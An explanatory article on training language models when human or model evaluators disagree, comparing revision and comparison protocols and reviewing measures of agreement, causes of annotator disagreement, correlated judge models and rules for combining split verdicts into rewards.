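# Training language models when evaluators disagree: rounds of revision or comparison of independent attempts

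## The two protocols and the problem they address

A large language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it, then learns to give answers that people want. The later training depends on evaluators, who are people or other models that score, compare or criticise what the model writes. Researchers call the model in training the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses an action in each situation. Here the situation is a prompt and the action is an answer.

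Evaluators often disagree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that the people who labeled training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early attempt to make GPT-3 follow instructions, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, they paid only one labeler for most comparisons, so most of the disagreement a second labeler would have revealed went unrecorded. They also warn that the average preference may be the wrong target when labelers disagree. For example, if a text disproportionately affects a minority group, a developer may want to give more weight to labelers from that group.

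An output is contested when evaluators who have seen the same material give conflicting verdicts on it. The developer can then give the model the criticism and have it revise the output over several rounds, or sample two or more separate answers to the same prompt and have the evaluators compare them. Either procedure can be used to update the model's weights.

### How a verdict changes the weights

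The weights are the numbers that determine how probable each next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. All the training methods below adjust them so that some text becomes more probable after a given prompt, or less. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics, writes several of them in one form, as

$$\text{coefficient} \times \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}),$$

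where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, $q$ the prompt and $o_t$ the token at position $t$ of an output. The gradient gives the direction in which to move the weights so that the token becomes more likely. The methods differ in whose text they use and in the sign and size of the coefficient.

Supervised fine-tuning takes a prompt and an answer that someone considers good, and raises the probability of each token in that answer with a constant coefficient of 1. Evaluators' verdicts affect training only by deciding which answers enter the dataset, and no term in the update lowers the probability of a bad answer.

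A reward model is a second network that reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x, y)$, however many evaluators contributed to its training data. Developers usually fit it to comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that an evaluator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers per prompt and fit the reward model to every pair in each ranking. They then used reinforcement learning to train the policy to write answers with a high $r$, minus a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model it started from.

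Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, does without the separate network. It needs only preference pairs: two outputs for one prompt, $y_w$ marked as preferred and $y_l$ as the other. Each output $y$ gets a score

$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

which is positive if the policy now makes $y$ more likely than the reference model $\pi_0$ does. The reference is a frozen copy, normally of the policy as it stood before training, and $\beta$ controls how closely the new policy keeps to it. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(s(y_w) - s(y_l))$, averaged over the pairs. Each step pushes the likelihood of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, and the push is stronger the more the policy, measured against the reference, still favours the wrong one.

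Group-relative reinforcement learning scores several attempts at one prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the coefficient

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

up to some clipping and a penalty for drift, with 64 attempts per question in the reported run. The method needs spread among the scores. If all the attempts come out equal, none stands above the average and the group gives the policy nothing to learn from.

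### Where the two approaches come from

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from comparisons to two 2011 papers that independently proposed inferring an agent's objective from preferences between behaviours instead of numerical rewards. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled up the idea in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors picked the better of two clips, each one to two seconds long, and a reward function fitted to their picks was used to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots. The fitting assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which allowed for error but not for raters who want different things. Written feedback came into language-model training more slowly. Some work from 2016 onwards used it to rank candidate outputs. In *Training Language Models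 with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) argued that each comparison conveys little information. They instead wrote feedback on 100 summaries, had a model revise the summaries accordingly, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the best revisions. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones about half the time. The same group developed this approach into Imitation learning from Language Feedback in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023). In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used revision followed by comparison in a single pipeline.

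### The protocols step by step

The revision protocol goes as follows, in the notation of Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*:

1. The policy receives a prompt $x_0$ and writes an attempt $y_0$.
2. The evaluators read the attempt and write critiques $c_0$, which say what is wrong with it or how to change it.
3. The developer appends the attempt and the critiques to the prompt, which gives a longer prompt $x_1$.
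4. The policy writes a new attempt $y_1$ from $x_1$. That completes one revision round.
5. The rounds continue up to a fixed number, or until the output is good enough to stop.
6. If the aim is training, the developer turns the record into one of the signals above, for instance by fine-tuning on the last attempt, by pairing it with the first, or by rewarding every attempt.

The comparison protocol is shorter:

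1. The policy receives $x_0$ and writes two or more independent attempts, each from $x_0$ alone.
2. The evaluators read all the attempts and rank or score them.
3. The developer combines the verdicts into a preference pair, or into one score per attempt.
4. If the aim is training, the pair goes into DPO or a reward model, or the scores go into group-relative reinforcement learning.

In revision, the prompt includes the earlier attempt when the policy writes the next one, so each version builds on the last and may inherit its structure and faults, whereas independent attempts don't build on one another. The revision prompt also includes the evaluators' reasons. In comparison, the evaluators' verdicts only raise or lower the probability of an attempt, and the policy never receives their reasons, even if they wrote them out in full.

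The two protocols therefore pass the evaluators' disagreement to the policy in different forms. In revision, the prompt can contain conflicting comments such as "be blunter" and "be kinder", and the policy has to respond to both. Under comparison, someone must first resolve, average or discard the disagreement, and the policy receives only the resulting reward. Revision only postpones that decision for the developer, because anyone who trains on the record in step 6 must still decide whether the revised version is better than the original, and the evaluators may disagree about that too.

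### A business plan and three evaluators

Suppose a user asks for a review of a weak business plan. The policy can produce a long, frank answer (X), a warm answer of medium length (Y), or a short, neutral answer (Z). Three evaluators read them.

| Evaluator | Values | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | candour | X, Z, Y |
| 2 | warmth | Y, X, Z |
| 3 | brevity | Z, Y, X |

Suppose the policy starts with X under revision. Evaluator 1 asks only that the criticism stay in. Evaluator 2 writes that the tone will crush the user and that the review should open with whatever is sound in the plan. Evaluator 3 writes that it is far too long. The policy now has X and all three critiques in its prompt. It might produce a short review that opens kindly and still states plainly why the plan will fail. All three evaluators could accept that, since candour, warmth and brevity are in tension but compatible.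 The policy might instead make the review shorter and kinder by leaving out the worst findings. Evaluators 2 and 3 would then be happier, but evaluator 1 would object, and the next round would start from a review without the findings the user most needed.

In the comparison protocol, the policy writes X, Y and Z separately and the evaluators rank them as in the table. Each answer gets one first place, one second and one last, so their average ranks are equal. Comparing the answers in pairs produces a preference cycle: two of the three evaluators prefer X to Z, two prefer Z to Y, and two prefer Y to X. The result therefore depends on which pair the developer happens to show. If the pair is X and Z, X wins, DPO raises the probability of X and lowers that of Z, and the policy shifts towards answers like X. But X differs from Z in length as well as in candour, and the label does not record which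 difference led the evaluators to prefer X. The update may well make reviews longer, even though nobody asked for that.

### Using a protocol and training on it

Either protocol can run without training, at inference (while the model is answering a user). In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds, with all its earlier drafts and critiques in the prompt. Across seven tasks, with the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models of the time, this improved results by about 20 percentage points on average, though hardly at all in mathematics, where the models mostly failed to notice their own errors. In the comparison protocol, the model generates many answers, a reward model picks the best, and the user sees only that one.

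Training is supposed to leave something behind once the evaluators have gone. The quantity to watch is first-attempt performance, the quality of the policy's answer before it receives any feedback. Song and colleagues write it as

$$J_{\text{SingleTurn}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x_0, y)\right], \quad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_0),$$

the expected reward $R$ of an answer that the policy writes from the original prompt alone. They set this against the obvious objective for training on revision rounds, which is the expected sum of the rewards over all attempts in the conversation. A policy can increase that sum by getting better at using critiques while its first drafts stay as they were. And that is roughly what they observed: ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole conversation improved the second attempt and did little for the first. They point out that the objective would still make sense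 if one replaced the critiques with meaningless tokens, so nothing in it forces the policy to learn from what the critiques contain.

How much this matters depends on whether the model will still get feedback after training. A coding model can often run its program and read the error message, in which case skill at revision is useful in itself. But the user with the business plan gets one review, and the three evaluators won't be there to request revisions.

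Comparison leaves a smaller gap between training and use. The policy writes its attempts from $x_0$ alone, which is all it will have in use, so reinforcing the preferred attempt makes it more likely in the same setting where the user will see it. But evaluators can only choose among the attempts the policy happens to write. When *DeepSeekMath* tested its 7-billion-parameter model before and after group-relative training, the majority answer among several samples was right more often, but the chance that at least one sample was right did not improve. The paper interprets this to mean that training made the model favour correct answers it could already produce. This was one small model from early 2024, tested on mathematics, so the result may not generalize. It does fit the business-plan case, though. If the policy never writes a review that is short, kind and frank, ranking X, Y and Z cannot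 reinforce one. A revision round might produce such a review, but the developer would then have to train the policy to write it on the first attempt.

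## Finding contested outputs and the causes of disagreement

To use either protocol on contested outputs, a developer first needs to find them, which requires at least two verdicts on each candidate. The developer also needs a rough estimate of how often evaluators would agree by chance, since even two who never read the answers would agree fairly often.

### Agreement and luck

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two evaluators give the same verdict. It flatters evaluators who lean the same way. Suppose two of them compare pairs of answers, agree on 80% of the pairs, and each choose the first answer shown 70% of the time. If they chose blindly at those rates, both would pick the first answer in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both would pick the second in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. They would therefore agree 58% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck and divides by the room left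 above it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The same 80% would give a kappa of 0.60 if each evaluator chose the first answer half the time, and −0.11 if each chose it 90% of the time. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more evaluators.

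Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judge models (language models that serve as evaluators) with human labels. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with expert human verdicts, every model's raw agreement exceeded its kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, but it was only 0.51, compared with raw agreement of 85%.

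Chance explains only part of that gap, because the raw figure leaves out the comparisons that humans called a tie, while kappa includes them. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third. On that assumption, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% raw agreement with the ties counted, so roughly half of Gemini's gap comes from the ties and half from chance agreement. The average gap was smaller on two other benchmarks, at about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. The ties matter a good deal to someone looking for contested outputs, but the figure usually reported omits them.

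### What people disagree about

Kappa measures agreement across a whole set of items, so to find individual contested outputs, a developer needs a rule for how large a split must be to count. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, applied such a rule to two datasets of human judgments. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and could call a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between the two answers' scores as a slight preference and anything larger as significant.

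A pair of answers counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, excluding pairs on which every annotator recorded a tie or only a slight preference. By this rule, about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Weighted kappa, a measure of annotator agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. A stricter rule, under which each answer must have at least one annotator who significantly preferred it, gives 11% and 15%. This reverses the order of the datasets, so the share of contested outputs depends a lot on how strong a disagreement must be to count.

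The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below don't sum to 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
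| Refusals (four categories) | 4–20% each | 0–4% each |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most frequent cause of disagreement in both datasets. The frequencies describe answers from models of 2024 or earlier. When three of the researchers labeled the causes of disagreement for 50 new pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately, with kappas just under 0.6.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites these results as evidence that pure annotator error explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. However, the last row counts mistakes in the models' answers, which isn't quite the same as counting annotator errors. Annotators may have missed those mistakes, but they may also have noticed them and weighed them differently, which isn't an error.

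Most preference data has one label per pair, so it would be useful if a model could predict which pairs people will dispute. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether a small difference between the rewards for two answers predicts a diverging pair. They measured how often a method ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random undisputed one, so guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, scored lowest. Models trained to predict a spread of scores for each answer did better, but the best reached only 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, a judge model declared a winner about as often in diverging pairs (74%) as in pairs on which people largely agreed (73%). On this evidence, a single evaluator's confidence can't replace a second verdict, though all these models date from 2024 or earlier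 and newer ones may do better.

### When both answers are acceptable

Some apparent disagreements come from the form the evaluators fill in. If two annotators think both answers are fine but the form requires them to pick one, they may pick different answers, and the dataset will record a disagreement that doesn't exist. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced choice with letting raters mark every option they find reasonable, and concludes that forced choice captures less information when the task is underspecified.

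In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked twenty Malaysian participants to mark each answer to a prompt as acceptable or not, rather than choose one. The 107 prompts covered locally sensitive subjects, and each had three answers and was judged by three people. The paper gives the example of when Malaysia became independent, for which both 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed, are defensible answers. In 70% of the judgments a participant accepted more than one answer. On 79% of the prompts at least two answers had majority approval, so keeping one winner per prompt would have discarded answers that most judges accepted.

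The 79% is weak evidence of shared approval. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority approval, because a majority required only two votes out of three. Chua and colleagues do report written justifications that make sense for several of the discarded answers, and they found that participants who accepted more answers sided with the majority no less often. The study supports the narrower conclusion that evaluators often accept several answers when the form lets them, though it had only 20 participants and used prompts chosen to be value-laden.

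When annotators must choose one of two answers, a split vote can have several causes. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish them, however many labels the developer collects. A 50–50 split produces the same data whether every annotator guessed, half of them firmly prefer each answer, or they all find the answers equally good and picked one because they had to.

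Asking the same annotators twice separates firm preferences from the rest. Let $D_{\text{between}}$ be how often two different annotators disagree, and $D_{\text{within}}$ how often an annotator contradicts their own earlier verdict. Then

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}})$$

measures the lasting disagreement between people. If half the annotators firmly prefer each answer, two of them disagree half the time and nobody contradicts themselves, so $\tau = 1$. If everyone guesses, both rates are one half and $\tau = 0$. Annotators who like both answers equally and pick at random also give $\tau = 0$, and to tell them from guessers one has to add a "no preference" option.

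The proof assumes that evaluators judge afresh the second time, so someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will look firmer than they are. The method also needs a lot of labels. Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data, with 512 ordinary labels per question plus up to 64 repeat pairs and 64 labels that allowed abstention. MultiPref, by comparison, has four labels per pair. A developer would have to pool similar prompts and estimate $\tau$ for the group, which shows what kind of disagreement is typical of the group but can't identify the kind for a single output.

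### When the rule allows two readings

Evaluators often judge an output against written rules instead of their own taste, such as those in a model specification, a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for places where these specifications give unclear guidance. They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307, had models write over 300,000 requests that set the two values against each other, and collected answers from twelve models. A judge model then scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. For each request, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores on each value and used the larger of the two as their measure of disagreement.

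This measures variation between answers, so evaluators may not disagree about any single answer to a divided prompt. Divided prompts are still useful for finding contested outputs. A majority of the evaluators flagged all five OpenAI models' answers under OpenAI's specification on 9.7% of the most divided prompts, compared with 0.7% of the prompts where the models answered most alike.

The evaluators in that check were also models: Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the full specification and judged whether an answer complied with it. Claude flagged 48% of the 5,000 answers as problematic, and the other two flagged about 36% each. Pairs of evaluators agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of answers. At these flag rates, any two would agree on at least half the answers by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.42 for all three.

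In one case, the model wrote a homeschool science curriculum for a parent who wanted to leave out evolution and climate change and still prepare the children for college. o3 judged the answer compliant, partly because the curriculum contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it non-compliant because the specification requires factual accuracy and the curriculum deliberately omitted two well-established theories. They disagreed because the specification doesn't settle whether omissions can make a curriculum inaccurate when every statement in it is true, not because either evaluator had overlooked something in the answer.

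Zhang, Sleight and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to interpretation like this rather than oversight. They designed the requests to provoke conflicts, so the kappa would probably be higher on ordinary prompts.

### Why nine judges may amount to two

A natural way to find more contested outputs is to add evaluators, and model evaluators are cheap. But if they tend to make the same mistakes, each new one adds little. Suppose the errors of $n$ evaluators each have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The variance of the average error is then $\sigma^2(1 + (n-1)r)/n$. For $m$ independent evaluators it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes to which the panel amounts:

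$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

With no correlation, $m = n$. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, $m$ is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52, or about 2. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because $m$ cannot exceed $1/r$, which here is about 2.3.

Kohli (2026) measured the 0.44 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven families on comparisons from RewardBench. The paper's main experiment used a different task, in which judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people. For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 on items where the judge disagreed with the human majority and a 0 on the rest. The correlation between these records, averaged over all 36 pairs of judges, was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. A second method, which doesn't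 assume that every pair is equally correlated, gave 2.16.

Because the judges' mistakes were correlated, the panel's majority verdict was hardly more accurate than the best single judge, at 72.0% against 71.8%. In simulations where the judges kept their individual error patterns but made their mistakes independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Using judges from different companies didn't help much, since the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

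Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority views, but ambiguity seems to account for only a small part of the problem. If 45 of 100 people chose a label and a judge agreed with them, the method counts the judge as wrong, so judges that share a sensible reading will look correlated. Kohli repeated the calculation on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, and the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

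A panel of models can agree on outputs that people would dispute, so it will miss many of them. All nine judges on the panel gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, whereas about 0.02% would have been wrong if the judges had erred independently. The spread of the judges' votes also correlated only weakly (0.30) with the spread of human labels. By a rougher estimate from the same data, ten human labels carried as much information as four to six independent votes, so a few people will probably find more disputes than several extra models.

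### Sorting the causes

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers to identify five sources of bad annotations: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. Problems that look the same in the labels can need different fixes. The paper also warns that agreement doesn't prove a label is right, because annotators can all misread an instruction in the same way.

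Four causes account for most of the disagreement over outputs that a developer can act on. The procedure below tests for them in order of the effort each test takes. The check for evaluator error has the most evidence. The checks for prompts and rules are inferred from the kinds of disagreement described above, so the developer should try them on a small sample first. Before starting, the developer should have each evaluator's separate verdict and reason, and should have allowed evaluators to accept both answers. If they do accept both, there is no disagreement to explain.

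1. Evaluator error. Give the evaluator the same comparison again later, with the answers in the opposite order. If the verdict changes, it was probably a slip or a guess. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends excluding or downweighting labels from people who had no real preference, and lists low consistency on repeated questions as a sign of them. For model evaluators the swap matters more than the repeat. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when asked again, with a reliability of 0.992, yet its verdict changed on 19% of MT-Bench comparisons when the answers traded places. A steady verdict can also rest on a factual mistake. If the answer contains something checkable, such as a sum or a citation, show the evaluator the correct version and see whether the verdict survives.

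2. An unclear prompt. Ask each evaluator to write down what the user wanted. If their accounts differ, rewrite the prompt once for each reading and have everyone judge each version. If the split disappears within each version, the prompt was the cause. HelpSteer2 has a neat example, a request to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One answer introduced itself as a server and described its merits, and the other displayed a command prompt. An evaluator who knew which of these the user meant would have little trouble choosing. Sometimes the prompt simply lacks the information needed to judge the answer, and no rereading will supply it. The developer then has to add the information or drop the item.

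3. An unclear rule. Ask each evaluator which rule they applied and what it requires in this case. If their answers differ, whoever is responsible for the rule should choose a reading and write it in. For the homeschool curriculum, that would be a sentence on whether leaving out established science counts as inaccuracy. The evaluators then judge a fresh set of similar outputs, because on the original one they could just repeat the decision they had been given. If kappa rises, the wording was at fault. Sometimes two evaluators cite different rules, each of which they have read correctly, and the specification then needs to say which takes priority.

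4. A difference in values. This is what remains when the verdicts survive repetition and swapping, and the evaluators agree about what the user wanted and what the rules require. It shouldn't be diagnosed by elimination alone, since any error that slipped through the earlier checks ends up here too. A better test is whether the same people divide the same way on other prompts. In the business-plan example, evaluator 1 should prefer the franker of two performance reviews as well, and evaluator 2 the warmer one. If they do, clearer instructions won't bring them together, and the developer has to decide how to combine their verdicts or whether to train on that output at all.

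## Turning a split verdict into a training signal

To train on an output that evaluators disagree about, a developer must combine their verdicts into a single reward or preference pair. The rule for combining them determines what the policy learns from the output, and sometimes whether it learns anything.

### What each rule rewards

Suppose three evaluators score answers from 1 to 10, and the policy writes three answers to one prompt. The contested answer scores 9, 3 and 6, the even answer scores 6, 6 and 6, and the poor answer scores 3, 3 and 3. The table shows the coefficient each answer would receive in group-relative reinforcement learning. A positive coefficient makes the policy more likely to produce that answer, and a negative one makes it less likely.

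| Rule | Contested (9, 3, 6) | Even (6, 6, 6) | Poor (3, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |
| Reward 1 if most evaluators give 5 or more | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |
| Average, then weight by agreement | 0.24 | 0.71 | −1.41 |
| Drop if scores spread over more than 30% of the scale | 0 | 1.22 | −1.22 |
| Reward 1 only if every evaluator gives 5 or more | −0.71 | 1.41 | −0.71 |
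| Use the least satisfied evaluator's score | −0.71 | 1.41 | −0.71 |

The agreement weight is one minus the gap between the highest and lowest scores as a fraction of the scale. For the contested answer, the weight is 1 − 6/9, or one third.

Averaging lets evaluator 1's three extra points cancel evaluator 2's three missing ones, which is reasonable only if a point means the same to both. If evaluator 1 never gave more than 8, the contested answer's average would fall to 5.67 and the even answer would win, although nobody had changed their mind. A majority vote mostly avoids this problem because it ignores how strongly each evaluator feels, but then evaluator 2's objection has no effect, and the result would be the same if the 3 were a 1.

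The drop rule doesn't push the policy towards or away from the contested answer, but it does push it towards the even one. The last two rules push the policy away from the contested answer exactly as hard as from the poor answer, which nobody liked.

The contested and even answers tie under the average and the majority vote, so neither rule gives the developer a preference pair for DPO. The last two rules do give a pair, with the even answer preferred.

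A developer who has votes on pairs can also leave them uncombined and train on each vote separately. Suppose a share $p$ of the evaluators prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and let $m = s(y_1) - s(y_2)$ be the difference between the two DPO scores. The loss for this pair of answers is then

$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-m),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(m) = p$. After a 2–1 vote, training stops widening the gap at $m = \log 2 \approx 0.69$, and after a tie it aims for no gap at all. If the developer keeps only the majority label, $p$ becomes 1 and the loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, so training widens the gap as if everyone had agreed. Keeping every vote is therefore a way to weight by agreement.

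### Averages, majorities and single raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained models on one set of human ratings under five rules. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate model answers on a five-point scale. Each of the 1,761 prompt–answer pairs had about three raters, and the raters disagreed on 85% of the pairs. The researchers used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings, then had GPT-4o mini score the toxicity of the models' output.

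Every rule reduced toxicity. Keeping every rating reduced it most, by 0.242, followed by averaging (0.229), taking the majority (0.158), using one rater (0.146) and keeping only the pairs that all raters agreed on (0.039).

The amount of data probably explains part of this ranking. If raters agreed on only about 15% of pairs, the unanimous set was much smaller than the others, so a small effect would be unsurprising regardless of how useful unanimous labels are. Keeping every rating gave the models about three ratings per pair instead of one. The amount of data matters less when comparing averaging with using one rater, because both leave one label per pair. Averaging did much better, so the additional raters' scores contained information that the models could use.

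Using the majority rating was hardly better than using one rater. With three raters and five categories there is often no majority, and when there is one, it leaves out how far the dissenter's rating was from it. In a separate comparison, Ali and colleagues found that reducing the five-point ratings to two categories shrank the effect from 0.242 to 0.198, so the finer gradations seem to help.

They conclude that disagreement may be an essential safety signal. The toxicity score doesn't fully support that conclusion, because GPT-4o mini may rate a model as less toxic even if the model serves the dissenting raters no better. The choice of raters also affected toxicity. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than models trained on men's, about half the gap between averaging and majority voting.

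### Dropping what the judges dispute

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested a drop rule in group-relative training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with eight attempts per prompt. Two judge models scored each attempt against a written rubric (a list of criteria for that question). The measure of disagreement was

$$d = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}}{L - 1},$$

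where $L$ is the number of points on the scale. If $d$ exceeded a threshold, the attempt received the mean reward of the attempts that remained in its group. Its coefficient was then zero, as in the drop row of the table above.

They also tried weighting the judges by confidence. A judge model assigns a probability to each possible score, and its weight is $1/(1+V)$, where $V$ is the variance of that distribution. If one judge puts all its probability on 5 and another splits it evenly between 2 and 4, their weights are 1 and 0.5, and the weighted average of their expected scores is 4.33 instead of 4. Because the weight depends only on each judge's own confidence, two equally confident judges that contradict each other still count equally.

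The results below are for HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by experts. The untrained model scored 0.257.

| Judges used in training | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | – | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | – | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average, drop | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Average, drop | 0.295 |
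| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Confidence-weighted | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Confidence-weighted, drop | 0.364 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that plain averaging doesn't beat the best single judge and that dropping disputed attempts helps more than anything else they tried. Their best setting beats every individual judge, and it still ranked first when a model from another family regraded the answers. But dropping disputed attempts doesn't reliably help. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini as judges, averaging and dropping scored 0.295, well below either judge alone.

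The rule also doesn't easily explain how the results vary with the threshold. On a 1,000-question subset, the combination of Gemini and DeepSeek scored 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 with 2% of attempts dropped, 0.330 with 5% and 0.301 with 9%. A rule with a steady effect would be unlikely to lower the score at 2% and raise it at 5%, so part of the variation probably comes from chance differences between training runs. The confidence intervals for HealthBench don't capture those differences, because they come from resampling the test questions. For the science questions, the researchers trained five times in each setting. The best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, which isn't a significant difference.

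They also warn that the rule may discard attempts where one judge noticed a safety problem that the other missed. In the worked example, the evaluator who gave a 3 may be the only one who checked the facts.

### Rewarding agreement itself

A developer can also make agreement part of the reward. In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model both to answer questions and to write the rubrics that a small judge uses to score the answers. A rubric earned reward if it led the judge to score the better of two answers higher. With a single 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the resulting policy averaged 69.3% across twelve benchmarks.

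Li and colleagues then replaced the one judge with five small ones and tried three rules for rewarding a rubric. The first used the average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers, the second added a bonus for agreement among the judges (measured by Fleiss' kappa), and the third used the share of judges who picked the better answer, minus a penalty for disagreement. They describe the resulting policies as comparable to the single-judge one. This is only indirect evidence about how to combine verdicts, because the rules determine which rubrics the model learns to write, not how the judges' verdicts on the policy's answers are combined.

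The agreement bonus had a mixed effect on the rubrics. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, rubrics trained with the bonus led to the better answer on JudgeBench 66.1% of the time, against 62.6% for rubrics trained without it. With OLMo-3-7B as the judge, the bonus lowered the score to 31.1%, against 38.0% without it. Li and colleagues write that the five-judge rubrics consistently beat the single-judge ones, but the single-judge rubrics scored 40.2% with OLMo, higher than both OLMo figures above.

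### Do strict rules make answers bland?

If the reward is the lowest score any evaluator gives, the policy can gain only by addressing what the least satisfied evaluator dislikes. The easiest way to do that is often to leave something out, so the business-plan review could lose its most serious findings.

Mistaken objections add to this pressure. If each evaluator independently rejects 10% of good answers by mistake, three evaluators will between them reject 27% and nine will reject 61%. A specific answer with many claims gives evaluators more to object to, so they probably reject it wrongly more often than a vague one.

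Part of the problem comes from taking the lowest score separately for each answer. The developer could instead average each evaluator's scores over many prompts and then maximise the lowest of those averages. With $r_k$ as evaluator $k$'s score, the two objectives are

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\min_k r_k(x, y)\right] \quad \text{and} \quad \max_\pi \; \min_k \; \mathbb{E}\left[r_k(x, y)\right].$$

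Suppose three evaluators score the policy's answer to one prompt 9, 3 and 6, and its answer to another prompt 3, 9 and 6. Each evaluator's average is 6, so the objective on the right gives this policy 6, the same as a policy whose answers always score 6 with every evaluator. The objective on the left gives it 3. Averaging over prompts first, as the objective on the right does, would let the policy be blunt in one review and gentle in another, but it requires the same evaluators, or the same groups of evaluators, to score many prompts.

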